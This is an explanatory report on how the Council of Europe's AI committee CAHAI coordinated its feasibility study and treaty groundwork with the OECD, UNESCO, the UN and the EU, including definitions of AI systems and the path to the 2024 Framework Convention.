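# How the Council of Europe's AI committee CAHAI coordinated with the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and other international bodies

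## What CAHAI was and which other bodies were writing AI rules

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was an intergovernmental committee of the Council of Europe that met from November 2019 to December 2021. Its task was to find out whether an international legal framework for artificial intelligence was feasible and what it should contain. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 and negotiated the treaty that came out of this work, the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

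The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, was writing AI norms in the same years as CAHAI. So were UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and the European Union. Many governments belonged to all of these bodies, and at CAHAI's first meeting some delegations asked how to avoid duplicating work.

### The Council of Europe and the European Union

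The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU and from two EU bodies with similar names, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. It had 47 member states in 2019, according to its *First meeting of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019). Its members included every EU country, as well as Turkey, Ukraine, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and, until March 2022, Russia.

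The Council of Europe works mainly on human rights. All its member states have ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, and anyone who believes that one of them has violated it can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. The organisation has also produced treaties on technical subjects, including Convention 108 on data protection, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, so a treaty on AI would have been consistent with its past practice.

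The two organisations differ most in how they make law. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state (27 since the United Kingdom left in January 2020), and courts enforce it. The Council of Europe instead drafts treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them, and issues recommendations, which are not binding. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), its director of legal advice, Jörg Polakiewicz, told CAHAI in July 2020 that recommendations address only member states, whereas countries outside the organisation can join a convention. A Council of Europe treaty could therefore apply well beyond Europe if governments there chose to join it.

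### CAHAI's mandate, structure and outputs

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up CAHAI on 11 September 2019. Under the terms of reference in the Council of Europe's *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), CAHAI was to examine whether a legal framework for AI, covering systems from design to use, was feasible and what it might contain. The framework had to be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and CAHAI had to consult widely.

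The list that follows sets out what the committee had to "take into account". It includes "relevant existing universal and regional international legal instruments" and the ongoing work of other international and regional organisations. This is a weak requirement, because a committee can take a text into account and then write the opposite. Under a firmer line further down, CAHAI "shall co-ordinate and consult with other intergovernmental committees working on the subject", but it is unclear whether this includes committees outside the Council of Europe.

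The mandate gave each member state one vote. The EU (including its Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA), the OECD, UNESCO and the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe could each send a non-voting representative at their own expense. The committee called these bodies "participants". Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States, which are observer states to the Council of Europe, could attend on the same terms.

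For CAHAI's work, the Council of Europe budgeted for two three-day plenary meetings a year, about €114,000 in annual meeting costs, and one and a half secretariat posts. That left little capacity to follow three other organisations' drafts closely.

Three working groups did most of the drafting and consulting: a Policy Development Group, a Consultation and Outreach Group and a Legal Framework Group. CAHAI produced two main documents. The first, the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), considered whether a legal framework was needed and possible. CAHAI adopted it unanimously in December 2020. The second, whose title begins "Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence", outlined what a framework could contain. The Council of Europe's *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting* (2021) records that the committee adopted it at that meeting, held from 30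 November to 2 December 2021. Both documents went to the Committee of Ministers, and neither was legally binding.

Despite the unanimity of December 2020, states had disagreed about whether the study should recommend a binding instrument. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, a primer for non-specialists, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) summarise the study's conclusion simply as that a new legal framework is needed, but such a framework need not be a treaty. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) shows that Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia favoured a binding instrument, possibly alongside non-binding ones, while the Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and Israel wanted the study to list the options without recommending any. The compromise was that a framework "could include" a binding instrument.

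### The other texts

The feasibility study lists many organisations whose work CAHAI took into account, including the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the G20. Of all the organisations listed, three mattered most because they were producing general norms for AI rather than rules for one sector.

| Text | Date | Legal force | Governments concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | Soft law | 36 OECD members at the time, plus six other countries |
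| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Begun November 2019, adopted November 2021 | Soft law | 193 member states |
| European Commission White Paper on AI | February 2020 | None: a policy paper for consultation | 27 EU member states |
| AI Act proposal | 21 April 2021 | None as a proposal; directly binding once adopted | 27 EU member states |
| CAHAI's two documents | December 2020 and December 2021 | None: groundwork for a possible treaty | 47 Council of Europe member states |

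"Soft law" here means principles, recommendations and guidelines that states endorse without taking on a legal obligation. The OECD's short, general principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The OECD pairs them with advice to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. UNESCO has far more member states than the OECD, and its text puts more emphasis on ethics and culture. The White Paper was the European Commission's first outline of a law focused on "high-risk" uses of AI. The AI Act proposal turned that outline into a draft regulation, with obligations for the companies that build and sell such systems.

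Coordination was harder than the table suggests because, for most of its existence, CAHAI was trying to fit its work to documents that were still changing. When it first met, only the OECD's text was finished. CAHAI adopted its feasibility study four months before the Commission published the AI Act proposal, and UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation days before CAHAI's last plenary opened.

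### Germany in all four processes

Germany belonged to the Council of Europe, the OECD, UNESCO and the EU throughout, and it played an unusually large part in CAHAI. Wolfgang Teves, who headed a digital strategy division in the federal justice ministry, presented German policy at the first plenary and won a seat on the Bureau, the small group that steered the committee between meetings. In September 2020 the Policy Development Group made him its chair, with Zoltán Turbék of Hungary as co-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020). This group drafted the feasibility study.

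Germany took over the chairmanship of the Committee of Ministers, to which CAHAI reported, on 18 November 2020. It already held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, which ran to the end of December, so for about six weeks one government presided over both bodies. Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, told the Bureau in November that AI was among the top priorities of Germany's Committee of Ministers chairmanship (Council of Europe, *Abridged Meeting Report*, 2020). Christian Kastrop, a German state secretary, spoke for that chairmanship at CAHAI's December plenary. He recalled the work of UNESCO and the European Commission, and added that the Council of Europe, with its 47 members, reached far beyond the EU's borders.

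A government that belongs to several of these bodies can carry an idea from one to another. In July 2020 Germany asked CAHAI for a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for more dangerous applications. The European Commission's White Paper had proposed much the same approach five months earlier. This is weak evidence that Germany brought the idea from the EU, because Russia and Japan, both outside the EU, also argued for a risk-based approach at CAHAI. Even a government that belongs to every body can take inconsistent positions if it sends its justice ministry to one meeting and its economics ministry to another.

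### Duplication and contradiction

When several organisations write rules on one subject, they can duplicate each other's work or contradict each other by setting norms that a state cannot follow at the same time.

These bodies were already duplicating each other's work. By the end of 2020 a Commission expert group, the Commission's AI Watch observatory, the OECD and UNESCO had each written an account of what "AI" means, and the Council of Europe observed that no consensus had emerged. CAHAI commissioned experts to map existing AI instruments and ethical guidelines while FRA was mapping AI policies. Such overlap mostly takes up staff time and tries delegates' patience. It can also do some good, because a principle that several bodies reach separately carries more weight than one that a single body announces.

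Contradictions between AI rules are less common than they may seem, because one rule must require what another forbids. If one text requires an audit of an AI system and another requires an audit plus an entry in a public register, a state can satisfy both by following the stricter one. Russia suggested a rule that could have caused a contradiction in December 2020, when it proposed that CAHAI's rules should ensure that AI systems and training datasets could be used "without hindrance" in all participating states. The EU's AI Act, as proposed four months later, would have barred high-risk systems from the EU market until they had passed a conformity assessment, which checks them against EU requirements. If a treaty had included the Russian clause without qualification, an EU member such as Germany could not have complied with both the treaty and the Act.

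Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich mapped ethical guidelines for CAHAI. They found that many of the guidelines share the same principles (transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy), but that people disagree about how to interpret those principles. That disagreement can go unnoticed while the guidelines are soft law. Once lawyers turn "transparency" into a legal obligation, someone has to decide what it requires, and two organisations may decide differently.

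The prospect of a treaty therefore made conflicts between the rules more serious. A government that faces two incompatible recommendations can follow the one it prefers and risks embarrassment at worst. A government that has ratified a treaty is legally bound to the other parties and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It can enter a reservation only when it joins, an amendment needs other states to agree, and withdrawal defeats the purpose of joining. For an EU member state, a conflicting EU rule would be binding too, and the Commission can take a state that breaks EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. The state would have to break one obligation to keep the other. A treaty adds much less to the problems caused by duplication, because a state that has promised the same thing twice can keep both promises with the same action.

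At the December 2020 plenary, several delegations warned about overlapping or conflicting rules. The Netherlands warned of rules "overlapping and being contradictory", Sweden wanted care to keep any new instrument from overlapping with existing ones, and Turkey pointed to possible conflict between national and international law. The Netherlands and Sweden were also among the delegations least convinced that a binding instrument was the right answer, so their warnings probably served partly as arguments against a treaty, though they could still be right. A footnote in the feasibility study states that new Council of Europe regulation should not contravene the organisation's existing instruments, such as the Oviedo Convention and Convention 108. The study has no such explicit rule for the OECD, UNESCO and the EU, and instead uses the mandate's softer formula of taking their work into account.

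### The instructions to coordinate

At the opening plenary in November 2019, some delegations made the first call for coordination, asking CAHAI to work with other organisations, above all the EU and the OECD, to "promote synergies and avoid any duplication". The Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019) lists this request among preliminary points of which the committee only "took note". The committee gave the Bureau a narrower instruction to map existing work, binding instruments and soft law, along with the risks and opportunities of AI, and to use the results in deciding whether a definition of AI was worthwhile and what legal framework would suit.

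Ten months later, on 23 September 2020, the Ministers' Deputies, the ambassadors who conduct the Committee of Ministers' regular business, considered CAHAI's first progress report. They told CAHAI to press on with the report's conclusions while having regard to "synergy and complementarity" with the work of other international organisations, in the words of the Council of Europe's review of the year. In the same decision, they enlarged the Bureau from seven members to nine, as Russia had proposed in July. The Council of Europe's short public notice, *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 23 September 2020* (2020), mentions the feasibility study but not the synergy clause.

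The ministers' wording went further than the delegations' because complementarity meant adding something other bodies lacked, as well as avoiding duplication. For the Council of Europe, that was human rights law and the possibility of a treaty open to countries outside the EU. But "having regard to" is hardly stronger than "take into account", and the phrase came with no rule about which organisation should give way if two drafts conflicted.

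## How the OECD, UNESCO and the UN took part in CAHAI's work

### Seats on the committee

By April 2021, nine international bodies held seats at CAHAI as participants, according to the Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021). The EU bodies were the European Commission, FRA and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The others were the OECD, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and four UN bodies: UNESCO, the World Health Organization, the children's agency UNICEF and the UN human rights office. The committee had 129 delegations in total, including 47 member states and 26 internet companies and trade associations.

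The OECD, UNESCO, the OSCE, the World Health Organization and UNICEF all sent apologies for CAHAI's first plenary in November 2019, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019). UNESCO was holding its General Conference that month. The EU bodies sent five representatives, and a Commission official also attended as a speaker. Delegations at the plenary asked CAHAI to work with the EU and with the OECD, which was absent.

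The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2011) lets participants speak and make proposals, but a proposal can go to a vote only if a committee member sponsors it. The secretariat must send participants the same papers it sends members, normally at least 20 days before a meeting. An OECD official could therefore read a draft and object to a conflicting clause before the committee debated it.

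Under the same rules, an ad hoc committee like CAHAI votes only on procedure, so the participants' lack of a vote mattered less than it might seem. The committee states its conclusions as unanimous recommendations or, if that proves impossible, as a majority recommendation that notes the dissenting opinions. The more important difference was that participants could not hold up a consensus. If a member state such as the Netherlands objected to a sentence, the committee had to find other words or record a dissent, but it could hear an objection from the OECD and proceed without doing either.

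The rules also require the secretariat to tell members about relevant work in other international organisations, to avoid duplication and achieve "synergies". The rules took effect in 2012, before CAHAI existed, so its 2020 briefings were partly routine.

### The briefings of July and December 2020

CAHAI discussed cooperation with other international organisations at its second plenary, held online from 6 to 8 July 2020. According to the Council of Europe's minutes, the OECD's representative described the organisation's AI principles and its support for national AI policies. The OECD wanted to keep cooperating on the policies that Council of Europe member states were developing.

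The next speaker represented the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, an expert group appointed by the UN Secretary-General in 2018. He described a planned global advisory body on AI, which would connect existing initiatives and share expertise but not write norms. He saw two links with CAHAI's work, as the new body could bring regional organisations into its network and help good practices spread beyond Europe. He invited CAHAI to join the work, but the Secretary-General did not convene the advisory body until October 2023, almost two years after CAHAI's last meeting.

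UNESCO's representative said that a first draft of its Recommendation was online and open for consultation. The representative also urged the organisations to work together and seek "complementarity and not competition", since each had something specific to add to the regulation of AI.

UNESCO's plea for complementarity was easy to agree with because it left open who should do what. A plausible division of work was between a non-binding text for almost every country and a possible treaty for fewer. Two months later, the Ministers' Deputies asked CAHAI for "synergy and complementarity". They may have taken the phrase from UNESCO, but international organisations use both words so often that the resemblance is weak evidence.

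All three speakers offered CAHAI a way to influence their organisations' work: UNESCO was taking comments, the OECD wanted cooperation and the UN panel wanted a partner. CAHAI took note of what they had said and stressed the importance of continued coordination, but it made no decision at the meeting to send comments to UNESCO, nominate someone to an OECD expert group or accept the UN invitation. The Council of Europe could comment on other organisations' plans, and had done so in the Commission's consultation on its White Paper. Governments may also have carried ideas from CAHAI into the UNESCO and OECD negotiations, but such influence is hard to trace. The invitations of July 2020 are the clearest evidence of any influence by CAHAI on the other organisations' work.

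The next briefings were on 17 December 2020, the last day of the third plenary. The agenda in the Council of Europe's abridged report allotted a total of 25 minutes to UNESCO, the OECD, the Commission and FRA, followed by 20 minutes for discussion. The Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020) puts attendance at the plenary at more than 200, so only a few attendees can have spoken in the discussion.

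In *CAHAI 3rd Plenary Meeting*, an observer's notes on the meeting, the IT Law Institute at Istanbul Bilgi University (2020) recorded that UNESCO was close to finishing its Recommendation and was teaching people who work in the courts about AI and human rights. The OECD explained its five principles, as it had in July, and said that the G20 had drawn on them for its own. CAHAI thanked the speakers and repeated word for word its July conclusion about coordination and complementarity.

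A six-minute presentation is long enough to announce a timetable, point to a draft and give delegates someone to contact. A delegate who heard that UNESCO's text was almost final, for example, knew that their government had little time left to check it against CAHAI's plans. But six minutes is too short to compare two texts clause by clause, which is how drafters find contradictions.

The December briefings also came very late. CAHAI had spent the previous two days going through all ten chapters of the draft feasibility study, and it adopted the study later on the day of the briefings. According to the IT Law Institute, only amendments to the final chapter were still open when the four organisations finished speaking. The July briefings were better timed because the Policy Development Group had not yet drafted the study.

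Participants had a better chance of changing the wording in the debates on individual chapters. The secretariat had compiled written comments on the draft from member states, participants and observers, and CAHAI reviewed them. In the debate on the early chapters, one speaker pointed to the OECD's continuing work on the definition of AI.

### The mapping studies

CAHAI also looked for overlap more thoroughly by having experts compare the existing texts. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, studied the binding instruments on data protection, health, democracy and justice. He was already the scientific expert of the committee that oversees Convention 108. He identified the instruments' guiding principles and considered how to apply them to AI. At the July plenary, he told CAHAI that existing human rights treaties provided a suitable common basis, but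 he also recommended a specific binding instrument that would combine general principles with some more detailed rules. Non-binding texts would deal with particular sectors.

*AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) covered the soft law that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued. According to the Council of Europe's feasibility study, the sample was 116 documents, mostly from Europe, North America and Asia. Transparency was the most common principle, but the guidelines did not specify whether a developer should publish source code, open the training data to auditors or do something else. Only just over half of the documents mentioned human rights.

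CAHAI asked the Policy Development Group to use both studies. When the group discussed the chapter on existing instruments in October 2020, delegates praised it but wanted to know more about where protection was still missing, according to the Council of Europe's report of that meeting. The final feasibility study endorses the experts' main conclusions and includes a long analysis of the gaps. It finds "no legal vacuum", since human rights law applies whatever technology is in use, but it identifies several weaknesses:

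- Existing rights are often too general to settle questions about AI. The right to a fair trial, for example, could include a specific right to examine and challenge evidence based on an AI system.
- No binding international instrument guarantees human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability for AI systems in general. Convention 108+, the updated data protection treaty, helps only where a system processes personal data.
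- Court remedies mainly protect individuals whose rights have been breached. They work less well when AI damages an election or the legal system as a whole.

The OECD's principles already covered transparency, robustness and accountability, so they mainly lacked legal force. The feasibility study notes that ethics guidelines depend on the goodwill of those who are supposed to follow them. It also finds that UNESCO's draft mentioned human rights and the rule of law but did not focus on the challenges AI poses to democracy. On this reasoning, a treaty could repeat much of what the OECD and UNESCO had written and still add something, because it would make those commitments legally binding.

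This is a good argument that soft law has limits, but not that it had failed. When CAHAI adopted the study, the OECD's principles were 19 months old and UNESCO had not yet adopted its Recommendation, so there was little time to see what either would achieve. Some members of the Policy Development Group argued that soft law guides national legislation and prepares the way for binding rules. Japan had warned in July that binding rules could create a hostile market and leave countries behind technologically. According to the IT Law Institute, Canada wanted any new instrument to rest on a very detailed analysis of the gaps in existing ones. Even Ienca and Vayena saw a place for soft law alongside binding rules, especially where developers and the people affected have similar interests and the risk to rights is low.

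The gap analysis led to a rule against duplication. The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which CAHAI had adopted in December 2021, recommends adapting human rights for AI only where careful examination shows that existing standards do not protect people sufficiently. The rule concerns general international law, above all human rights treaties. For the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and the EU, the document recommends only that a treaty "take into account" their existing and upcoming frameworks.

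### The definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system determines which systems a treaty covers. If two organisations define the term differently, a company's or public authority's software may be subject to one set of rules and exempt from the other. At the July 2020 plenary, Slovenia and Poland asked CAHAI to start from existing definitions, referring to the work of bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, and to develop them only where necessary. Germany also wanted common definitions, while Belgium thought a strict definition of AI was unnecessary.

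The OECD and UNESCO definitions were difficult to combine. In 2019 the OECD had defined an AI system by its function, as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. UNESCO's draft of September 2020 referred instead to systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". Resemblance is a problematic test because people change their minds about what looks intelligent. The OECD has used the example of optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text. The general public no longer thinks of it as AI, although it relies on textbook AI methods.

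CAHAI's finished feasibility study gives its own description of AI rather than adopting either definition. It calls AI a "blanket term" for applications with capabilities that people commonly associate with human intelligence, which is closer to UNESCO's approach than to the OECD's. In October 2020, the Policy Development Group had heard that the draft tried to reflect the general views of other organisations.

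The study then describes AI systems as acting "in the physical or digital dimension", acquiring data about their environment, reasoning about it and deciding on the best action to reach a goal. This passage closely follows the definition that the Commission's expert group published in April 2019, which the study cites two paragraphs earlier but does not credit here. CAHAI's account of AI therefore borrowed most clearly from the EU's advisers, even though Slovenia and Poland had named the OECD and UNESCO.

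Members did agree that a future definition should be simple and technologically neutral, meaning it should not depend on a particular technique such as machine learning. An overly technical definition would soon be out of date, and states would apply a vague one in different ways. The study also pointed out that a treaty need not define its subject, as the Oviedo Convention does not define biomedicine.

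That option was still open in spring 2021, when CAHAI consulted the public. The digital rights group CDT Europe (2021) reproduced the questionnaire in its response. The possible answers included having no definition and focusing on the effects of AI systems, or using a simple, neutral definition such as "a set of sciences, theories and techniques". Several Council of Europe bodies, including the Commissioner for Human Rights, already used similar language, so the example did not come from the OECD or UNESCO.

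In the Possible elements, CAHAI recommended that a treaty define at least six terms: "artificial intelligence system", "lifecycle", "AI provider", "AI user", "AI subject" and "unlawful harm". It did not write the definitions, but said they should be compatible with those in other instruments "in so far as possible". The OECD had already defined an AI system and its lifecycle, and the Commission's AI Act proposal defined provider and user. Compatibility could therefore mean following different organisations for different terms.

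The January 2023 draft treaty from CAHAI's successor, CAI, also differed from the OECD's wording, defining an AI system as an algorithmic system that uses computational methods to perform functions commonly associated with human intelligence. In November 2023, OECD member countries approved a revised definition, according to the OECD (2024). *OECD Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the new text, and Article 2 of the Framework Convention, adopted in May 2024, is almost identical to it.

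| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Machine-based | Machine-based | Machine-based |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Operation | Not described | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
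| Effect on environments | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "may influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation between systems | Autonomy | Autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment | Autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment |

The revised definition more clearly covers systems that produce text or images, and it no longer requires a human to have defined the objectives. The treaty's explanatory report confirms that the drafters took their definition from the OECD. The only notable change they made was from "can influence" to "may influence". The treaty does not define any of the other five terms on CAHAI's list.

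CAHAI's members had agreed on technological neutrality and, as far as possible, compatibility with other instruments. The OECD approved the common wording 23 months after CAHAI's last meeting, so CAHAI could not have borrowed it. CAI eventually did what Slovenia and Poland had asked for, but only with the OECD's definition. CAHAI's recommendation may have encouraged that choice, though the governments negotiating the treaty had other reasons to make it. The EU was settling on similar wording for the AI Act, and the United States, which took part in the negotiations, already had a definition close to the OECD's 2019 text in its law, as *International definitions of ai* shows.

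## How CAHAI's work was fitted to European Union law

It was harder for CAHAI to fit its work to EU law than to the OECD's and UNESCO's soft law, because a treaty and an EU regulation could both bind the 27 EU states, which made up more than half of the Council of Europe's members.

An EU regulation also binds private companies directly, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* A software company in Munich would have to follow the AI Act, but a treaty would affect it only through the laws that Germany or the EU used to carry out the treaty.

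A treaty that protected people more than EU law did could cause as much trouble as one that protected them less, because an EU state could not always satisfy both texts by following the stricter one. The AI Act proposal aimed at full harmonisation, meaning that member states could not tighten its requirements unless the regulation let them. For example, it allowed most software that infers people's emotions, as long as its users informed the people exposed to it. If a treaty had banned such software outright, Germany would have had to forbid it under the treaty and allow it under the regulation.

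### Contacts with the Commission, 2019 to 2021

At CAHAI's first plenary in November 2019, Gabriele Mazzini, a legal officer in the Commission's digital department (DG CONNECT), presented an inventory of binding international rules that already applied to AI. He later led the drafting of the AI Act proposal, which came out 17 months after the plenary. It is unclear what CAHAI's delegates took from his talk. CAHAI later commissioned a study of the same subject from Alessandro Mantelero.

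The Council of Europe also replied to the Commission's public consultation on the White Paper, which closed in June 2020 and drew more than 1,200 responses. Jan Kleijssen drew CAHAI's attention to the reply in July. The reply could not have included an agreed CAHAI position on what a legal framework should contain, because the committee had held only one plenary by the time the consultation closed.

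According to the Council of Europe, a Commission official told the July plenary that the Commission would spend the following months identifying high-risk applications, using the White Paper's criteria, and working out what their operators would have to do. Under the White Paper's fairly narrow test, a system generally counted as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its particular use were risky.

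The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, had argued at the same plenary for nearly the reverse procedure. It wanted a human rights impact assessment for every application, and only then guidance on what counts as "high risk". The official said that the Commission was attentive to CAHAI's work, but the minutes record no debate between the Conference and the Commission on this point.

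By December 2020, delegates knew that an EU law was coming but not what it would contain. *CAHAI 3rd Plenary Meeting* records that the Commission's representative told them to expect a proposal in the first quarter of 2021 and again described the White Paper's risk-based approach. Waiting for the proposal before adopting the feasibility study would have taken four of the twelve months CAHAI had left.

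In 2021 CAHAI first had an EU text to work from. On 31 May and 1 June, six weeks after the Commission published its proposal, the Legal Framework Group examined a mock-up of a possible treaty, which it called "model provisions". The drafters could now compare the two texts clause by clause, and they had more reason to do so because foreign ministers meeting in Hamburg on 21 May had said that they were working towards a binding instrument covering all sectors.

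Claudia Luciani, a Council of Europe director, told the Consultation and Outreach Group on 22 June about two recent exchanges with EU officials, according to the Council of Europe's report of that meeting. Lucilla Sioli, a director at DG CONNECT, had presented the AI Act proposal at a meeting on information policy under the Committee of Ministers. On 18 June, the two organisations had also discussed AI at one of their regular meetings with the chair of the Article 36 Committee, an EU committee that deals with police and criminal justice cooperation. The EU presidency, which Portugal then held, agreed that AI was a topic of shared interest. The 18 June meeting was poorly suited to settling details, because a different group of national officials, the one for telecommunications, was negotiating the AI Act.

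Luciani said these exchanges were in the spirit of a Memorandum of Understanding that the two organisations signed in 2007. The Council of Europe's *Summary Report on co-operation* (2021) quotes the memorandum's main commitments: the organisations should develop legal cooperation to ensure "coherence between EU law and CoE standards", and the EU regards the Council of Europe as "the Europe-wide reference source for human rights".

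Read literally, the memorandum means that EU law should fit the Council of Europe's standards. In 2021, however, the Council of Europe had no general standard on AI for the Commission to follow, while the Commission had a complete draft law. The memorandum was a political commitment that left open which organisation should adapt its draft, and in practice the one that finished first had the advantage.

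### Luciani's division of labour

Luciani told the June meeting that the work of the two organisations was complementary. The EU's regulation was based on the internal market and the protection of personal data. The Council of Europe could add value by ensuring that the people who design, develop and apply AI fully respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She said preliminary analyses left "ample room" for compatible legal frameworks.

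This accurately described the proposal's legal basis. The EU has no general power to legislate on human rights, so the Commission relied on the EU's powers over the single market and, for some rules on biometric identification by the police, over data protection. The description was much less accurate about the proposal's content. The Commission listed respect for fundamental rights among the proposal's main objectives, and the high-risk uses included policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes, which are central concerns of the Council of Europe.

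CAHAI's Possible elements, adopted eight months after the proposal, covered much of the same ground:

| | AI Act proposal, April 2021 | Possible elements, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, or minimal risk | Categories such as low, high and unacceptable risk |
| Basis for the category | Mainly a list of uses | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
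| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Possible ban where scores decide access to essential services |
| Biometric systems | Ban on live remote identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Possible ban on some systems that identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, especially if they lead to mass surveillance |
| People affected by a system | No right of complaint in the regulation itself | Rights to information and to an effective remedy |

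The close resemblance in the first row suggests that CAHAI's drafters had the proposal in mind. The bans are weaker evidence of this. Respondents to CAHAI's own public consultation had raised more concerns about facial recognition and social scoring than about anything else, so CAHAI would probably have dealt with both even without the proposal. The Consultation and Outreach Group found no clear majority among respondents for or against a ban on facial recognition, which may be why CAHAI wrote of possible bans and left the choice to the treaty's negotiators.

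CAHAI named emotion recognition as a candidate for prohibition, while the Commission mostly proposed to allow it. This was a potential conflict of the kind that full harmonisation creates. The cautious wording avoided a contradiction in 2021 but left the question to be settled later.

Luciani's division worked better for remedies. The proposal mostly regulated companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them, and it offered little to people wronged by those systems. A human rights treaty could fill that gap, including in countries outside the EU. The gap had narrowed by the time the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its legislators had added a right to complain to a supervisory authority, a right to an explanation of some decisions, fundamental rights impact assessments for some users of high-risk systems, and a ban on most emotion recognition at work and in schools. These changes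 brought EU law closer to CAHAI's position, but they are weak evidence of its influence because the European Parliament and many campaign groups had also pushed for them.

### The Agency for Fundamental Rights

FRA had institutional ties to the Council of Europe that the Commission lacked. The Committee of Ministers appoints an independent person to sit on FRA's governing bodies, and made a new appointment on 1 July 2020. A few days later FRA told CAHAI about its field research on how public administrations and companies in some EU countries were using AI.

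The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published its study of AI, *Getting the future right*, on 14 December 2020, the day before CAHAI's third plenary opened. The study drew on about 100 interviews, mostly with officials and company staff in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, about uses such as welfare benefits, predictive policing, health care and targeted advertising. Most interviewees knew that data protection law applied to their systems but thought less about other rights, such as non-discrimination or access to a court. The interviews were useful to CAHAI because they covered what people who used AI did, while much of its other material dealt with what rules and guidelines required. CAHAI had no comparable evidence from the 20 Council of Europe members outside the EU.

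FRA summarised the report for CAHAI on the first day of the plenary and returned to it on the last. It called for mandatory impact assessments, oversight by public bodies and effective ways for people to complain. According to the IT Law Institute's notes, FRA's opinions were in line with the Council of Europe's standards.

In May 2021, CAHAI's Policy Development Group was working on a human rights impact assessment and decided to make it more practical by adding a checklist of questions. The Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights had recommended such assessments in 2019, so the idea did not originate with FRA's report, though the report may have strengthened the case for this work.

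FRA had its own seat at CAHAI and could tell the committee things that the Commission might not have chosen to say. When CAI began to negotiate the treaty, FRA was part of the EU's delegation, which the Commission led. FRA could advise the EU's negotiators, but other governments would hear its advice mainly as part of a common EU position.

### From member states to the Commission

EU governments had done much to lead CAHAI. Six of the seven members of its first Bureau, including the chair and vice-chair, came from EU states. But once there was a treaty to negotiate, EU law limited what those governments could do on their own.

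The EU has exclusive competence, meaning that it alone may act, when an international agreement could affect common EU rules or change their scope. This prevents member states from making commitments abroad that undermine laws they agreed in Brussels. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied this principle to another Council of Europe treaty, on broadcasters' rights, and ruled that only the EU could negotiate it. The AI Act was still a draft when CAI started work in 2022, but the Court also considers how EU law is likely to develop. Full harmonisation strengthened the Commission's case, because almost any treaty obligation on AI systems would affect the common rules.

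The Commission needed a mandate from the member states before it could negotiate. It requested one in August 2022 and received it in November. CAI already had a first draft, but the Commission asked it to postpone negotiations in the meantime. The committee began working through the text in January 2023, after a delay of a few months at most.

A longer delay was possible. The Council of Europe's 2021 report on cooperation with the EU mentions a deadlock that was preventing EU states from ratifying its convention on the manipulation of sports competitions, even though that treaty was already in force. The report also mentions a more successful case, in which the EU took an active part in negotiating a new protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime after obtaining a mandate in 2019.

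The European Data Protection Supervisor, which had taken part in CAHAI, commented on the draft mandate in October 2022. It supported a treaty, but wanted the EU's negotiators to give more weight to safeguards for people affected by AI systems and to seek bans on systems that pose unacceptable risks. These requests were close to CAHAI's Possible elements.

### Private companies and the clause on EU states

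The hardest dispute at CAI was about private companies. The United States, with some support from other non-EU governments, wanted the treaty's obligations to cover public authorities, and companies only where a state chose to include them. The Commission opposed a general exemption for companies. It had little to lose from this position, because the AI Act would bind companies on the EU market regardless of the treaty.

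The compromise in Article 3 applies the treaty fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must still address the risks, but it can either apply the treaty's main chapters or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. Norway applies the main chapters to companies. The EU does too, through the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law. Ukraine has chosen other measures but does not specify them.

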